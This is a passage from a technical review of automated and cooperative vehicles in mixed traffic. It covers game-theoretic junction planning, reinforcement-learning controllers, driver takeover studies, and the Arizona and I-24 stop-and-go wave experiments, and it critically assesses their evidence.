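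The weights also weaken the guarantee. For each pair of cars, the weighted score uses the average of the two drivers' weights on the shared term, here 0.55. With equal Shapley weights, the score is 1.75 if A gives way and −0.25 if B does. The best-scoring plan still has A giving way, although A now gains by driving on. Fang and colleagues state that the weighted game keeps its equilibrium, but they prove it only for the unweighted game. In practice, the method relies on the planner correcting the weights. If A keeps driving on and the planner raises the weight on A's own terms above 3, the plan in which B gives way scores higher.

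### What the simulations found

Fang and colleagues tested the method at a junction without traffic lights. Each trial had about eight cars, which started 30 to 50 metres from the stop line at 22 to 36 km/h. The group based the simulated human drivers on recordings from a junction in Shanghai, which it had sorted into aggressive, normal and conservative driving. A trial succeeded if every car got through within 40 seconds without a collision. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials that succeeded at each penetration rate.

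| Version | 37.5% CAVs | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93 | 93 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Shapley weights only | 90 | 91 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 97 |
| Driver weights only | 89 | 90 | 86 | 91 | 95 | 96 |
| Neither | 79 | 87 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 96 |

The two sets of weights together clearly helped when there were many human drivers, raising success from 79% to 93% when the share of CAVs was lowest. The smaller differences may be due to chance, which can probably produce a gap of two or three points in 100 trials. For example, switching off the driver weights lowered success from 99% to 97% even when every car was a CAV and there were no human drivers to estimate.

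In one trial without weight updates, the planner gave priority to a CAV already entering the junction, but an aggressive driver kept accelerating and the two vehicles collided. With weight updates and the same starting conditions, the planner detected that the driver was not slowing down and slowed two CAVs instead.

The full method had collisions in 1% of trials when CAVs made up 37.5% or 50% of cars, and in none at higher shares. Six other methods had collisions in 5% to 23% of trials at the lowest share. One of them, a cooperative game that assumes everybody will work together, had collisions in 18% of trials when 62.5% of cars were CAVs, which shows that this assumption can be dangerous. But no collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be intolerable at a real junction.

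Five of the six competing methods also became less successful as the share of CAVs rose, mainly because of longer delays. Fang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this because their simulated human drivers followed the IDM, which in effect made them pass in order of arrival. Many of the merging results in earlier sections depend on the same model. The Tongji simulations didn't test CAV shares below 37.5%, so they can't show whether the method helps when only one car in ten can take part.

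### The Tongji field test

The group then ran real cars at the Tongji Small Town test site. In the first run, two automated cars using a start-up's commercial software met a car driven by an experienced human driver. All three accelerated for 8 seconds, braked abruptly at about 10 seconds and blocked one another. The human driver left first. The automated cars stayed stopped until their safety drivers stepped in, at about 24 and 35 seconds.

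For the second run, the two automated cars used the Tongji method, and the group added three simulated human-driven cars. One of these drove aggressively, so the planner slowed one of the real automated cars to let it through. The real human driver had a radio this time and received an optional recommended speed. After 2 seconds, the driver considered accelerating, but noticed several vehicles approaching fast and decided to follow the recommendation. All the cars cleared the junction.

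The runs show that the software can control real cars ten times a second and adapt to a driver it has misjudged. They are much weaker evidence that the method itself prevented a deadlock, because the traffic, the software and the information given to the human driver all changed between runs. Other scenarios at the site had five to twelve vehicles, but only two or three were real CAVs.

### Perfect data and no lane changes

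Fang and colleagues assume that V2V messages give the exact position and speed of every vehicle within 80 metres, including human-driven ones. In practice, data on cars without radios would have to come from collective perception, which has errors. If a car 80 metres away is travelling at 9 m/s and the planner estimates 10 m/s, it will predict the car's arrival 0.9 seconds too early. Fang and colleagues class any separation below 1 second as high risk, so this one error could be nearly as large as the whole safety margin.

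The other main assumption is that nobody changes lanes before the bottleneck. This is fairly reasonable close to a small junction, but drivers on a motorway often move over to avoid a ramp. The planning zone would also have to be much longer on a motorway, because a car at 90 km/h covers 80 metres in 3.2 seconds, which is too little time to open a gap gently.

### Learning to cooperate by trial and error

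The Tongji planner needs an explicit formula for what each driver wants. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting a program try actions in a simulator and rewarding the results, until it mostly chooses actions that earn high rewards. In the multi-agent version, several CAVs learn at once. *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied the multi-agent version to roads that lose a quarter or half of their lanes.

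At each step, a CAV observes its own position and speed, those of the six nearest vehicles, the traffic density and speed in nearby lanes, and the road layout. It also knows what neighbouring CAVs have just decided, but for human drivers it has only their recent movements. It then picks one of five actions: carry on, move left, move right, accelerate or slow down. A separate set of rules cancels lane changes or applies the brakes if the gap or the time to collision becomes too small.

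All the CAVs share one reward, which combines their individual results (speed, distance from other vehicles and avoiding very low speeds) with their average speed and a bonus for getting through. Training went best with a weight of 0.6 on the individual results. It went worse when the reward left out either those results or the average speed, so some balance between individual and group results seems to matter here too. The speed terms cover only CAVs, so human drivers' delay does not count, whereas the merging coordinator of Choi and colleagues weighted it equally.

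A shared reward creates the problem of credit assignment. If traffic speeds up after ten CAVs have each done something different, it is unclear which action helped. Liu and colleagues use a critic, a second program that is used only during training, has data on every vehicle, and predicts how much reward the group will collect. When the group collects more than predicted, training makes the actions just taken more likely.

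The reward also gives more weight to the CAVs that are doing badly. A CAV with an individual result r gets a weight proportional to exp(−r/τ). If two cars have results of −1 and −0.5, the worse-off car gets 56% of the weight at the initial setting of τ = 2 and almost all of it at the final setting of 0.05. Training begins with all the cars and gradually concentrates on those doing worst. This only partly solves the credit problem, because every car still learns from the same group result and can be rewarded for another car's good move.

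Liu and colleagues trained the cars for 3 million steps, with 10 CAVs among 25 vehicles, then tested them on a different road with different traffic. They compared the trained cars with human drivers alone and with CAVs that followed two simple cooperative rules, CACC and a strong tendency to make room for lane changes. Each table cell gives average speed and the probability of a safety-critical event, such as a collision, emergency braking or a dangerously small gap.

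| Bottleneck and traffic | Human drivers only | Simple rules | Trained CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of lanes lost, 30 vehicles, 30% CAVs | 55 km/h, 8% | 60 km/h, 2% | 67 km/h, 0% |
| Quarter of lanes lost, 40 vehicles, 20% CAVs | 54 km/h, 8% | 52 km/h, 15% | 62 km/h, 0% |
| Half of lanes lost, 30 vehicles, 30% CAVs | 33 km/h, 20% | 38 km/h, 20% | 52 km/h, 20% |
| Half of lanes lost, 40 vehicles, 20% CAVs | 30 km/h, 19% | 38 km/h, 16% | 46 km/h, 9% |

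The trained CAVs were fastest in all four cases, even when only one vehicle in five was a CAV. Safety results were less consistent, with no improvement in the third case. The special critic was most useful in dense traffic. In the last case, a version without it drove at only 39 km/h, with safety-critical events at 24%, although that version was faster than the one with the critic in the training scenario, where traffic was light.

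Each test sent a fixed group of 20 to 40 vehicles along 1.3 kilometres of road, with no steady stream arriving behind them, so these speeds do not show that the road could carry more traffic. The simulator also prevented human drivers from hitting one another.

### Allowing for wrong predictions

A CAV can act earlier if it predicts what nearby drivers will do, but it may then act on a wrong prediction. In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) train CAVs to be more careful when the prediction is uncertain.

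For each human driver, the program estimates the probability of the same five actions. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. It then averages the entropies of the surrounding drivers, giving more weight to the closest. This average sets how far the true probabilities might differ from the predicted ones. During training, the program values each situation by the worst case within that range.

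Suppose a CAV can keep its speed or slow down beside a human driver who has a 90% chance of staying in lane and a 10% chance of cutting in. Keeping its speed is worth 10 points if the driver stays and −20 if the driver cuts in, for an average of 7. Slowing down is worth 5 either way, so a program that uses this prediction as it stands keeps the CAV's speed. The prediction's entropy is about 0.33 (using natural logarithms), so the cautious program plans for a chance of a cut-in as high as 43% instead of 10%. At 43%, keeping its speed is worth about −3 on average, so slowing down is better.

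This protects the car only when the program assigns high uncertainty to the predictions it gets wrong. If it wrongly gives a 99% probability that a driver will stay in lane, the entropy is close to zero and the car adds almost no extra caution. The method also treats drivers' actions as independent given the current traffic, but in a dense lane, when one driver brakes, the next usually has to brake too.

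Cheng and colleagues simulated roads with two, three and four lanes and no ramps. These are their results for three lanes. Travel time is in simulation steps, and a lower acceleration cost means a smoother ride.

| Method | Travel time | Acceleration cost | Trips without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVCM, a fixed car-following rule | 34.7 | 0.37 | 100% |
| rMAPPO, standard multi-agent learning | 49.4 | 0.66 | 91% |
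| P-DRL, predictions taken as certain | 38.2 | 0.27 | 98% |
| MAPPO-PIS, shared intentions | 55.2 | 0.21 | 96% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 31.6 | 0.20 | 100% |

The 36% saving in travel time over rMAPPO is impressive, but the fixed rule was harder to beat. That rule avoided collisions on all three roads, was only 9% slower here, and had an equal travel time on two lanes. The study's text and table disagree about some success rates, so a difference of a few points means little.

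When Cheng and colleagues left out the allowance for uncertainty, the cars kept most of the speed they had gained from prediction but completed fewer trips safely. Caution also slowed the cars among mostly aggressive drivers, where their method took 20.9 steps, compared with 18.2 for rMAPPO and 19.5 for the fixed rule, though the ride was far smoother.

The simulated human drivers in both learning studies follow the IDM, with aggressive, normal and cautious settings. Those in the Tongji study are more realistic because they consider what other cars are likely to do, but their preferences also stay fixed. No driver in any of the three sets of simulations behaves differently because another car is automated, or remembers how automated cars behaved in earlier encounters. The simulations also don't include occupants of CAVs switching the automation off.

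### Drivers who take back control

Some drivers switch off the automation and change lanes themselves. In FHWA's *Lane-Change Response to Infrastructure Warning About Lane Closure* (2025), 96 people drove a simulator towards an incident that blocked the right-hand lane. Half had Level 3 automation that would have changed lanes for them where the cones began, but 31 of those 48 people took over for the lane change.

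The group with automation changed lanes about 19 seconds later than the others, completed the change 4.6 seconds faster and steered less steadily. When FHWA excluded the 17 people who had kept the automation on, the group's lane changes were still 4 seconds shorter than those of ordinary drivers, so people who had taken over made at least some of the hurried lane changes. They may have grown uneasy as the car stayed in its lane while approaching the cones. If so, an earlier automated lane change might have prevented many of the takeovers.

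A driver who takes the wheel during a manoeuvre can disrupt cooperative driving. The car may have agreed to enter a gap at a certain time and speed, and its partner may already have slowed down for a plan that no longer applies. A CAV should therefore announce a takeover at once, and its partner should be ready to treat it as a human-driven vehicle.

The wording of the warning had more effect than the automation did. Drivers learned of the incident from an overhead sign 2.4 kilometres before it, from a dashboard alert, or from both. Some were told to slow down and others that the right lane was closed. Those told about the lane closure began to change lanes 38 seconds sooner than those told to slow down, which is more than 900 metres at the speed limit of 55 mph. Drivers who received both the sign and the alert took about 2.4 seconds longer to change lanes than those who saw only the sign,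 and steered more smoothly.

FHWA's simulator study of merging, also with 96 people, tested messages about a platoon. Each person joined a motorway four times, as one, three, five or seven automated cars approached with gaps of 0.7 seconds. At 55 mph that is 17 metres, so a five-metre car that squeezed in would have about 6 metres in front of it and 6 behind. Before they could see the platoon, half of the participants received an alert that gave its length and advised them to slow down and merge behind it. Cars with Level 3 automation that received the alert adjusted their speed gradually on the ramp, while those without it accelerated to 55 mph and then had to slow down to find a space.

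The study found some evidence that automation and messages affected how safely people merged, especially with longer platoons. But participants were often unsure which features were active, and the car did not always behave as they expected. A driver who does not understand why the car is slowing on a ramp may well take over there too. Participants in both studies were told to imagine they were late for an important doctor's appointment, so they may have been less patient than usual.

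### Do drivers exploit cars that give way?

The example of cars A and B shows why they might. If A is a human driver who drives on, B's best response is to give way, and A gets 5 points instead of 4. A driver who expects automated cars to yield can count on this every time. The Tongji method could strengthen the incentive, because it classes drivers who refuse to slow down as aggressive and clears the way for them.

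Several small experiments suggest that people treat automated cars differently. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) describes a field test by Soni and colleagues in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around automated cars. The drivers may have been exploiting the automated cars, or they may just have trusted them to react in time. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which drivers behaved differently only when they could recognise the car as automated.

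Chung and colleagues examined 7,636 lane changes on city roads in several US states, recorded by the sensors of Waymo's automated cars. They used a clustering program to sort the lane-changing drivers into two groups. Drivers in the first group, which they call cooperative, changed lanes slowly and smoothly, while those in the second moved over faster and accelerated harder. The program also divided the vehicles behind into those that slowed down, which they also call cooperative, and those that did not.

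The study's counts are slight evidence against the idea that human drivers exploit Waymo's cars by cutting in front of them more aggressively. Human drivers changed lane smoothly in 61% of cases when the car behind was a Waymo, and in 57% when it had a human driver. They slowed down for a Waymo that was changing lane in 32% of cases, compared with 25% for another human driver. Waymo's cars cooperated more often than human drivers in both roles, at 69% compared with 58% when changing lane, and 33% compared with 26% when another car moved in ahead.

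These figures are reassuring but don't rule out that people take advantage of Waymo's cars. If the cars leave larger gaps, people could exploit that and still move in smoothly. The vehicles behind that were labelled "cooperative" may also not have been cooperating. On average, they lost 5 m/s and braked at up to 3 m/s², which could equally describe drivers who were forced to brake or were approaching a queue. The data include only completed lane changes, so they omit drivers who closed the gap and kept the other car out. Chung and colleagues warn of inaccuracies in the recordings and present the work mainly as a demonstration of their method.

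They also estimated from the drivers' behaviour how much each side gained from cooperating. A social dilemma, where both do better by cooperating but at least one has a reason not to, arose for about 4% of the drivers changing lane and 11% of those behind. When Chung and colleagues simulated repeated encounters in which vehicles copied successful neighbours, cooperation increased over time. This is weak evidence about real drivers, who rarely know how well a neighbour's tactics have worked. The simulation also relied on a guess about how two automated cars would treat each other, because the recordings contained no such pair.

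In theory, drivers have a reason to exploit cautious cars, but the largest set of observations so far shows no sign that they cut in more roughly. That could change as people learn what to expect. A planner could limit how often a CAV voluntarily slows down for drivers who push in, to reduce the reward for doing it. But the CAV must still brake to avoid a collision, so a driver who is sure it will brake can force a way in.

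## Can a few automated cars smooth stop-and-go traffic?

In simulation, Choi and colleagues used an automated car to slow the human drivers behind it and open a gap for a merging car. Automated cars might also remove stop-and-go waves by influencing the drivers behind them. Researchers have tested this with real cars, first on a closed circle and then on a motorway.

### Waves on a circular track

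Sugiyama and colleagues spaced 22 cars evenly around a single-lane circle and had people drive them, each following the car ahead. A stop-and-go wave soon formed, even though there were no ramps or obstacles. The drivers had caused it by how they reacted to one another.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in Arizona, but one of the 21 or 22 cars could control its own speed while a person steered it. The circle was 260 metres around, slightly longer than Sugiyama's, because American cars are longer. A camera in the middle tracked every car, and a device in each car logged its fuel use.

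The researchers told the human drivers to drive as they would in rush hour and to concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened. This prevented the drivers from smoothing the waves themselves, but it may also have made the waves stronger than they would be in ordinary driving.

Once a wave had formed, the controlled car tried to hold a steady speed close to the average speed of the traffic. The experiment had three runs, each with a different way of doing this:

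- In run A, an observer supplied the speed and a program called FollowerStopper held it. The program slowed the car only when the gap became too short. With the car ahead at the same speed, that meant less than 6 metres, but if the controlled car was closing in at 3 m/s, it meant less than 15 metres.
- In run B, a trained driver did the same job with the pedals. The instruction was to average 14 mph, and later 16 mph, unless safety required less.
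- In run C, a program took the car's own average speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap, as its target. It needed no observer.

The table compares the period when the wave was present with the best period under control.

| Run | Spread of speeds (standard deviation) | Fuel per 100 km | Hard braking per car per km | Flow per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, program with a given speed | 3.31 → 0.64 m/s | 24.6 → 14.1 litres | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
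| B, trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 m/s | 21.8 → 17.0 litres | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C, program with its own average | 3.85 → 1.74 m/s | 29.0 → 20.9 litres | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The controlled car in run A nearly eliminated hard braking and cut fuel use by 42.5% across all the cars. When the human driver took back control of the car's speed, the stop-and-go wave returned, which is good evidence that the controlled car had been suppressing it.

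The chosen speed had to be close to that of the traffic. At 7.5 m/s the car matched it almost exactly, but at 8 m/s the car kept catching up with the one ahead and had to brake, and the spread of speeds rose from 0.64 to 1.56 m/s.

The gain in flow is less certain than the other results. Flow in run A was highest (2,133 vehicles an hour) after the controller was switched off, so the drivers may have sped up for other reasons. In run C, traffic became smoother but flow fell slightly. The percentages also come from the best stretch of each run, and no run lasted more than about ten minutes.

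In Run B, which used no automation, a human driver given a target speed halved the spread of speeds. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from holding a steady speed. A computer does this more precisely and keeps doing it when other cars overtake.

On the circle, though, nobody could overtake, and the wave kept returning to the controlled car, so the car had many chances to weaken it. On a motorway, each wave passes a car once, and human drivers further back can rebuild it.

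### Slowing down before the jam

Suppose the car ahead drives at 10 m/s for 30 seconds and then at 2 m/s for 30 seconds. A follower that holds 6 m/s for the whole minute covers the same distance. The gap between them grows by 120 metres in the first 30 seconds and shrinks by the same amount in the next 30, and the cars behind the follower never slow to 2 m/s.

This is called jam-absorbing driving, or "slow in, fast out". Stern and colleagues describe an earlier test of it with five cars on a closed course. The lead car slowed down as if it had met a jam, then sped up again. The third car had left a large gap beforehand, so it could keep its cruising speed, and the slowdown did not spread to the cars behind it.

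A 120-metre gap is hard to keep on a motorway. At 6 m/s it has room for about seven cars, and some drivers will move into it. The follower also has to begin slowing before the jam reaches it, but its radar detects only the car in front, at up to about 100 metres. Information from further down the road has to arrive by radio, so a connection might help a car that could otherwise smooth traffic alone.

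### Why ordinary cruise control can amplify a wave

ACC already controls the speed of many cars, but it aims at a gap and so copies much of what the car ahead does. A simple version sets the acceleration to

k₁ × (s − s₀ − vT) + k₂ × Δv.

Here s is the gap, s₀ the gap at a standstill, v the car's own speed, T the time gap the driver has selected, and Δv how much faster the leader is. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. With this rule, the condition for string stability given earlier becomes

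k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

If k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.5, for example, the left side is 2.4 at a time gap of 2.0 seconds, so waves die out. At 1.5 seconds it is 1.7, and the worst ripple grows by about 0.7% from one car to the next. At 1.2 seconds it is 1.3, and the worst ripple grows by about 3.3% per car, doubling after 22 cars.

The shorter setting is worse because it gives the car less room to close up when traffic slows. If traffic slows from 20 to 15 m/s, a car set to 2.0 seconds can let its gap shrink by 10 metres, but a car set to 1.2 seconds can let it shrink by only 6 metres. If the gap shrinks further while the car is still slowing to match the leader's speed, the car has to go slower than the leader to restore it, and the next car then copies that larger drop in speed. The shorter setting was also worse for almost all the unstable production cars in the 2019 study described earlier.

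With a stronger response to the speed difference, such as k₂ = 0.8, the line is just stable even at 1.2 seconds, although the ride may become jerkier.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest test of smoothing on an open road took place in November 2022, when the CIRCLES consortium of universities and carmakers put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras on tall poles recorded every vehicle's movements. The organisers recruited about 170 drivers, gave each a route and a lane, and asked them to switch on the controller whenever they drove towards the city in that lane.

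The drivers steered throughout. The cars did not change lanes by themselves or send messages to one another, and any coordination went through a server. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives the expected share of test cars as 1% to 3% of traffic, or one for every 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles.

The test week did not run evenly. The table follows the log in Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*.

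| Date | Main fleet | Extra test cars | Problems with the server or the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 14 Nov | Over 80 cars on ordinary ACC | 5 | Server gave only default values |
| Tue 15 Nov | None | 8 | Bad weather |
| Wed 16 Nov | Over 80 cars with the new controller | 10 | Server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thu 17 Nov | Over 80 cars with the new controller | 10 | Server slow or silent |
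| Fri 18 Nov | 100 cars with the new controller | None | None recorded |

### How the server chose a speed

The server received data from two sources. A commercial traffic service, INRIX, supplied the average speed across all lanes for each stretch of about half a mile. These data arrived every minute but were about three minutes old. In three minutes, a wave moving backward at 15 km/h travels 750 metres, nearly a whole stretch, so a target based only on INRIX data would come too late for some cars. The test cars supplied newer data, reporting their speed, position and lane every second.

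Lee and colleagues describe how the server turned these into a target:

1. It predicted current speeds from the recent history of the INRIX data.
2. It added the test cars' reports from the last minute, which took priority where the two disagreed, and so obtained an estimate for each lane.
3. For every point on the road, it averaged the estimated speeds over a fixed distance ahead. If the next 500 metres were moving at 90 km/h and the 500 metres after that at 18 km/h, the target would be 54 km/h.
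4. If it found a standing bottleneck, it set a zone of lower speeds before it, designed by reinforcement learning, to spread the arriving traffic out.
5. It published the result, and each car looked up the speed for its own lane and position.

The third step makes a car slow down before it reaches a jam, but averaging over distance gives a speed that is too high to avoid the jam altogether. A car driving that kilometre at the two actual speeds would take two minutes, an average of only 30 km/h. A car driving at 54 km/h would still catch up with the slow traffic, though more gently.

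### How the cars followed it

In 97 of the cars, all Nissan Rogues, a small computer operated the cruise control by imitating presses of the steering wheel buttons. It could set the maximum speed and one of three time gaps, roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The manufacturer's system still braked and kept the car from hitting the one ahead.

This arrangement made it possible to convert nearly 100 ordinary cars, but it limited control over them. The program could detect whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres, but not how far away it was. The speed setting also had to stay between 20 and 73 mph, and could be no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's current speed. The best speed on the Arizona circle, about 17 mph, was too low for these cars to select. In the slowest part of a wave, they could only follow the car ahead.

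The program had learned its behaviour in a simulator. A lead car replayed recordings of real drives on I-24, the controlled car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers came behind. Those drivers used the Intelligent Driver Model with settings that made waves grow. At each step the program received a reward:

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − vₛ)² − (c₃/n)ΣEᵢ − c₄H

- a is the car's acceleration, so the first penalty discourages hard braking and accelerating.
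- v is its speed and vₛ the server's target.
- ΣEᵢ is the rate at which the controlled car and the drivers behind it burn fuel, and n is the number of cars.
- H is 1 if the gap ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise.
- c₁ to c₄ are weights.

The reward needed so many parts because earlier, simpler versions failed. When it counted only the controlled car's own fuel and acceleration, simulated cars opened very large gaps and even crashed to avoid further penalties. Adding a penalty for bad gaps did not fix this. The whole line used less fuel only when the reward included the 24 cars behind and covered a longer period.

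The final program had two parts, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above, because the low-speed part slowed traffic from 72 mph to 52 when tested alone on a free-flowing simulated road. This saved a good deal of fuel, but few drivers would have welcomed the slowdown.

### One car and one wave

The clearest result from Nashville concerns a single car. Hayat and colleagues fitted a Toyota RAV4 with a controller that followed explicit formulas and could command acceleration directly. At every moment it worked out three accelerations and used the smallest:

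a = min(a_safe, a_target, a_anticipation)

The safety part starts from the highest speed at which the car could still stop in time if the leader braked as hard as possible:

v_safe = √( 2b × (h − s₀ + v_L² / 2b_L) )

In this formula, h is the gap, s₀ is the distance that must remain, v_L is the leader's speed, and b and b_L are the hardest braking of the follower and the leader. The second fraction is the leader's stopping distance, which the follower can also use. If the gap is 25 metres, s₀ is 5 metres, the leader is travelling at 10 m/s and both cars can brake at 5 m/s², the safe speed is 17 m/s. If the gap shrinks to 10 metres, the safe speed falls to 12 m/s.

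The target part adjusts the car's speed towards the one the server sends. If the server sends none, it uses the leader's average speed over about the length of one wave, plus extra speed to close a large gap. When the leader brakes, the anticipation part finds the gentlest braking that would still leave the safety distance if the leader continued to a stop. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s with the 25-metre gap and the leader brakes at 2 m/s², the controlled car needs to brake at only 1.1 m/s², so the driver behind has a smaller slowdown to react to.

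On 16 November, the controlled car drove through a wave in the second lane from the right. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² in the 1,400 metres of traffic ahead of the car and 9.4 m²/s² in the 400 metres behind it. The variance was therefore 52% lower behind the car, and the standard deviation, which is easier to relate to what drivers felt, was about 31% lower. The wave did not weaken in the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car.

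The improvement faded further behind the car. Each figure in the table compares all the traffic up to the given distance behind the car with the traffic in the 1,400 metres ahead of it.

| Distance behind the car | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

Oscillations reappeared after about 600 metres. The paper's introduction reports a 50% reduction over 1.4 km behind the car, but its table contradicts that, and its conclusion gives the distance as 600 metres.

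If one controlled car smooths 600 metres of its lane, and slow traffic has about 40 vehicles per kilometre, then roughly one car in 24, or about 4%, would have to be controlled to keep a whole lane smooth. At the expected 1% to 3%, the controlled cars in a lane would be 0.8 to 2.5 kilometres apart, and waves could grow again between them. This estimate is rough because it is based on one car in one wave.

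The run was also only partly automatic. The controller could switch off if another car cut in closely or the car ahead braked very hard, and it could not restart below 20 mph. In slow traffic the driver then followed the computer's instructions by hand, while a researcher watched the screen from the passenger seat. Some of the smoothing may therefore have been more like run B in Arizona than run A.

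### What the cameras recorded behind the fleet

The effect of the whole fleet is much harder to determine, because nobody knows what traffic on those mornings would have been like without the cars. Jang and colleagues considered the days too different to compare directly, so they compared vehicles close behind a car whose controller was on with vehicles further back.

For vehicles moving slower than 23 m/s between 7 and 8 am on 18 November, researchers measured how widely speed and acceleration varied. They used the determinant of the covariance matrix, which multiplies the variance of speed by that of acceleration and adjusts for any correlation between them. It was 10.23 for vehicles within 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. This 29% difference corresponds to standard deviations of speed and acceleration that are only about 8% lower, if both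 fell by the same proportion.

Over all three days with the new controller, average speed, fuel use and the spread of speeds all rose with distance behind a controlled car. Smoothing would produce this pattern, but there are at least two other explanations.

Vehicles just behind the controlled cars were slower. Jang and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the gaps that the controlled cars open to absorb waves, but the slowdown makes their fuel result harder to interpret. They report fuel burned per unit of time, and a slow car can burn less per hour while using more per kilometre. For example, a car that uses 8 litres per 100 km at 50 km/h burns 4 litres an hour, while one that uses 7 litres per 100 km at 80 km/h burns 5.6.

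Cut-ins and hard braking can switch off both ordinary cruise control and the RAV4's controller. Drivers may also have preferred to take over in rough traffic. If traffic was calmer when a controller was on, that could be partly because calm traffic allowed it to stay on.

The same doubt applies to the examples that Lee and colleagues pick out from their maps. Early on 16 November, a wave weakened as it passed two cars with their controllers on, grew as it passed four with their controllers off, and weakened again at the next group with controllers on. This suggests that the controllers may have weakened the wave. In another example, fuel use was high around 8:25 where all the controllers were off. But most of that stretch was uphill, where cars use more fuel anyway, and the congestion may have been the reason the controllers were off.

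Controllers were on 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to drivers growing more comfortable with the system and to traffic information reaching the cars more reliably. But Jang and colleagues record that on 17 November the server responded slowly or not at all because its calculations had become too heavy. The engineers fixed this only in time for 18 November, by storing the answers in advance. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. If Jang and colleagues' record is right, many cars on 17 November were probably driving without up-to-date targets, and the high share of active controllers is weak evidence of how well the full system worked.

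Comparisons between days don't settle the question either. Jang and colleagues report that speeds varied less on Friday, with the new controller, than on Monday with ordinary ACC or on Tuesday without the fleet. But the caption to Friday's chart gives a larger spread of speeds than Tuesday's, and the weather on Tuesday was bad.

A better experiment would switch the whole fleet's controllers on and off at random times within the same morning. Researchers could then use the cameras to compare traffic with the controllers on and off under similar conditions, including drivers well behind the cars and in neighbouring lanes.

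### Where the fuel savings come from

A March 2025 post on the Berkeley AI Research blog gives estimated fuel savings of 15% to 20% for traffic near the controlled cars, not for the road as a whole. The estimate appears to rest on the comparison by distance, so it has the problems described above. The fuel figures are also calculated from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road, whereas the Arizona cars logged their actual consumption.

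In simulations of one congested scenario based on I-24 recordings, Jang and colleagues found that cars went 9.1% further on a gallon when 4% of vehicles were controlled. They also tested other scenarios with the same share of controlled vehicles. Based on the mileage they report, the final controller cut fuel use by 17% to 23% when a stop-and-go wave came down the road, by about 3% at a bottleneck, and not at all in free-flowing traffic. Any single figure for the fuel saving therefore depends on how often a road has stop-and-go waves.

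The controller also got 15% more vehicles through the simulated bottleneck. But the simulator lowered the speed limit there as traffic became denser, so any controller that kept cars out of the bottleneck was bound to do well in this simulation.

The consortium also tested a program that worked without the server. It used only the car's own sensors and was trained to imitate a controller that had live traffic information. Over ten simulated scenarios, it saved 14.5% of energy on average, compared with 16.6% for the original controller. If that carried over to real roads, cars with no connection could get most of the benefit, and a simple change to production cruise control might achieve more than a network of servers. Information from further ahead should still matter for long jams, where a car has to start slowing well before its radar can detect anything.

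### Speed limit signs

Road authorities can already slow traffic before it reaches a jam by lowering variable speed limits, which are usually shown on overhead signs. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour are approaching a stop-and-go wave at 100 km/h, but only 1,800 an hour can leave it, so the wave grows. If the limit drops to 80 km/h, the cars already on the approach keep their 50-metre spacing for a while, so only 1,600 an hour reach the wave. The wave then shrinks, and may disappear if the approach is long enough.

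Signs address every driver in every lane, while a controlled car affects only the drivers behind it who don't overtake. Signs also need no new equipment in cars. But as Stern and colleagues point out, they are expensive to install, which limits how closely an authority can space them. With signs every 800 metres, a short wave can stay between two of them for three minutes. A controlled car moves with the traffic and can respond wherever it meets the wave.

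Reinforcement learning has also been used to set the speed limits shown on road signs, including on I-24 near Nashville. As with the cars, the effect is hard to prove because the same road cannot be observed with and without the system at the same moment. The system also depends on drivers obeying the signs. Combining the two methods could help, because a CAV that keeps to the posted speed also holds back the drivers directly behind it, including those who ignored the sign.

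## What do simulations predict as the share of automated cars grows?

Calming a stop-and-go wave only restores flow that a road has lost. A lane can carry more than 2,000 vehicles an hour only if its average headway falls below 1.8 seconds. The capacity gain from CAVs therefore depends on how closely they follow other cars and how often the car ahead is also a CAV.

### Capacity in mixed traffic

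Suppose a share p of the cars in a lane are CAVs, in random order. A car picked at random is then a CAV behind another CAV with probability p², and a CAV behind a human driver with probability p(1 − p). The remaining 1 − p of the cars have human drivers, who keep the same headway whatever is in front of them. Averaging the headways gives

capacity = 3,600 / [p² × h₁ + p(1 − p) × h₂ + (1 − p) × h₃],

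where h₁ is the headway of a CAV behind a CAV, h₂ that of a CAV behind a human driver, and h₃ that of a human driver.

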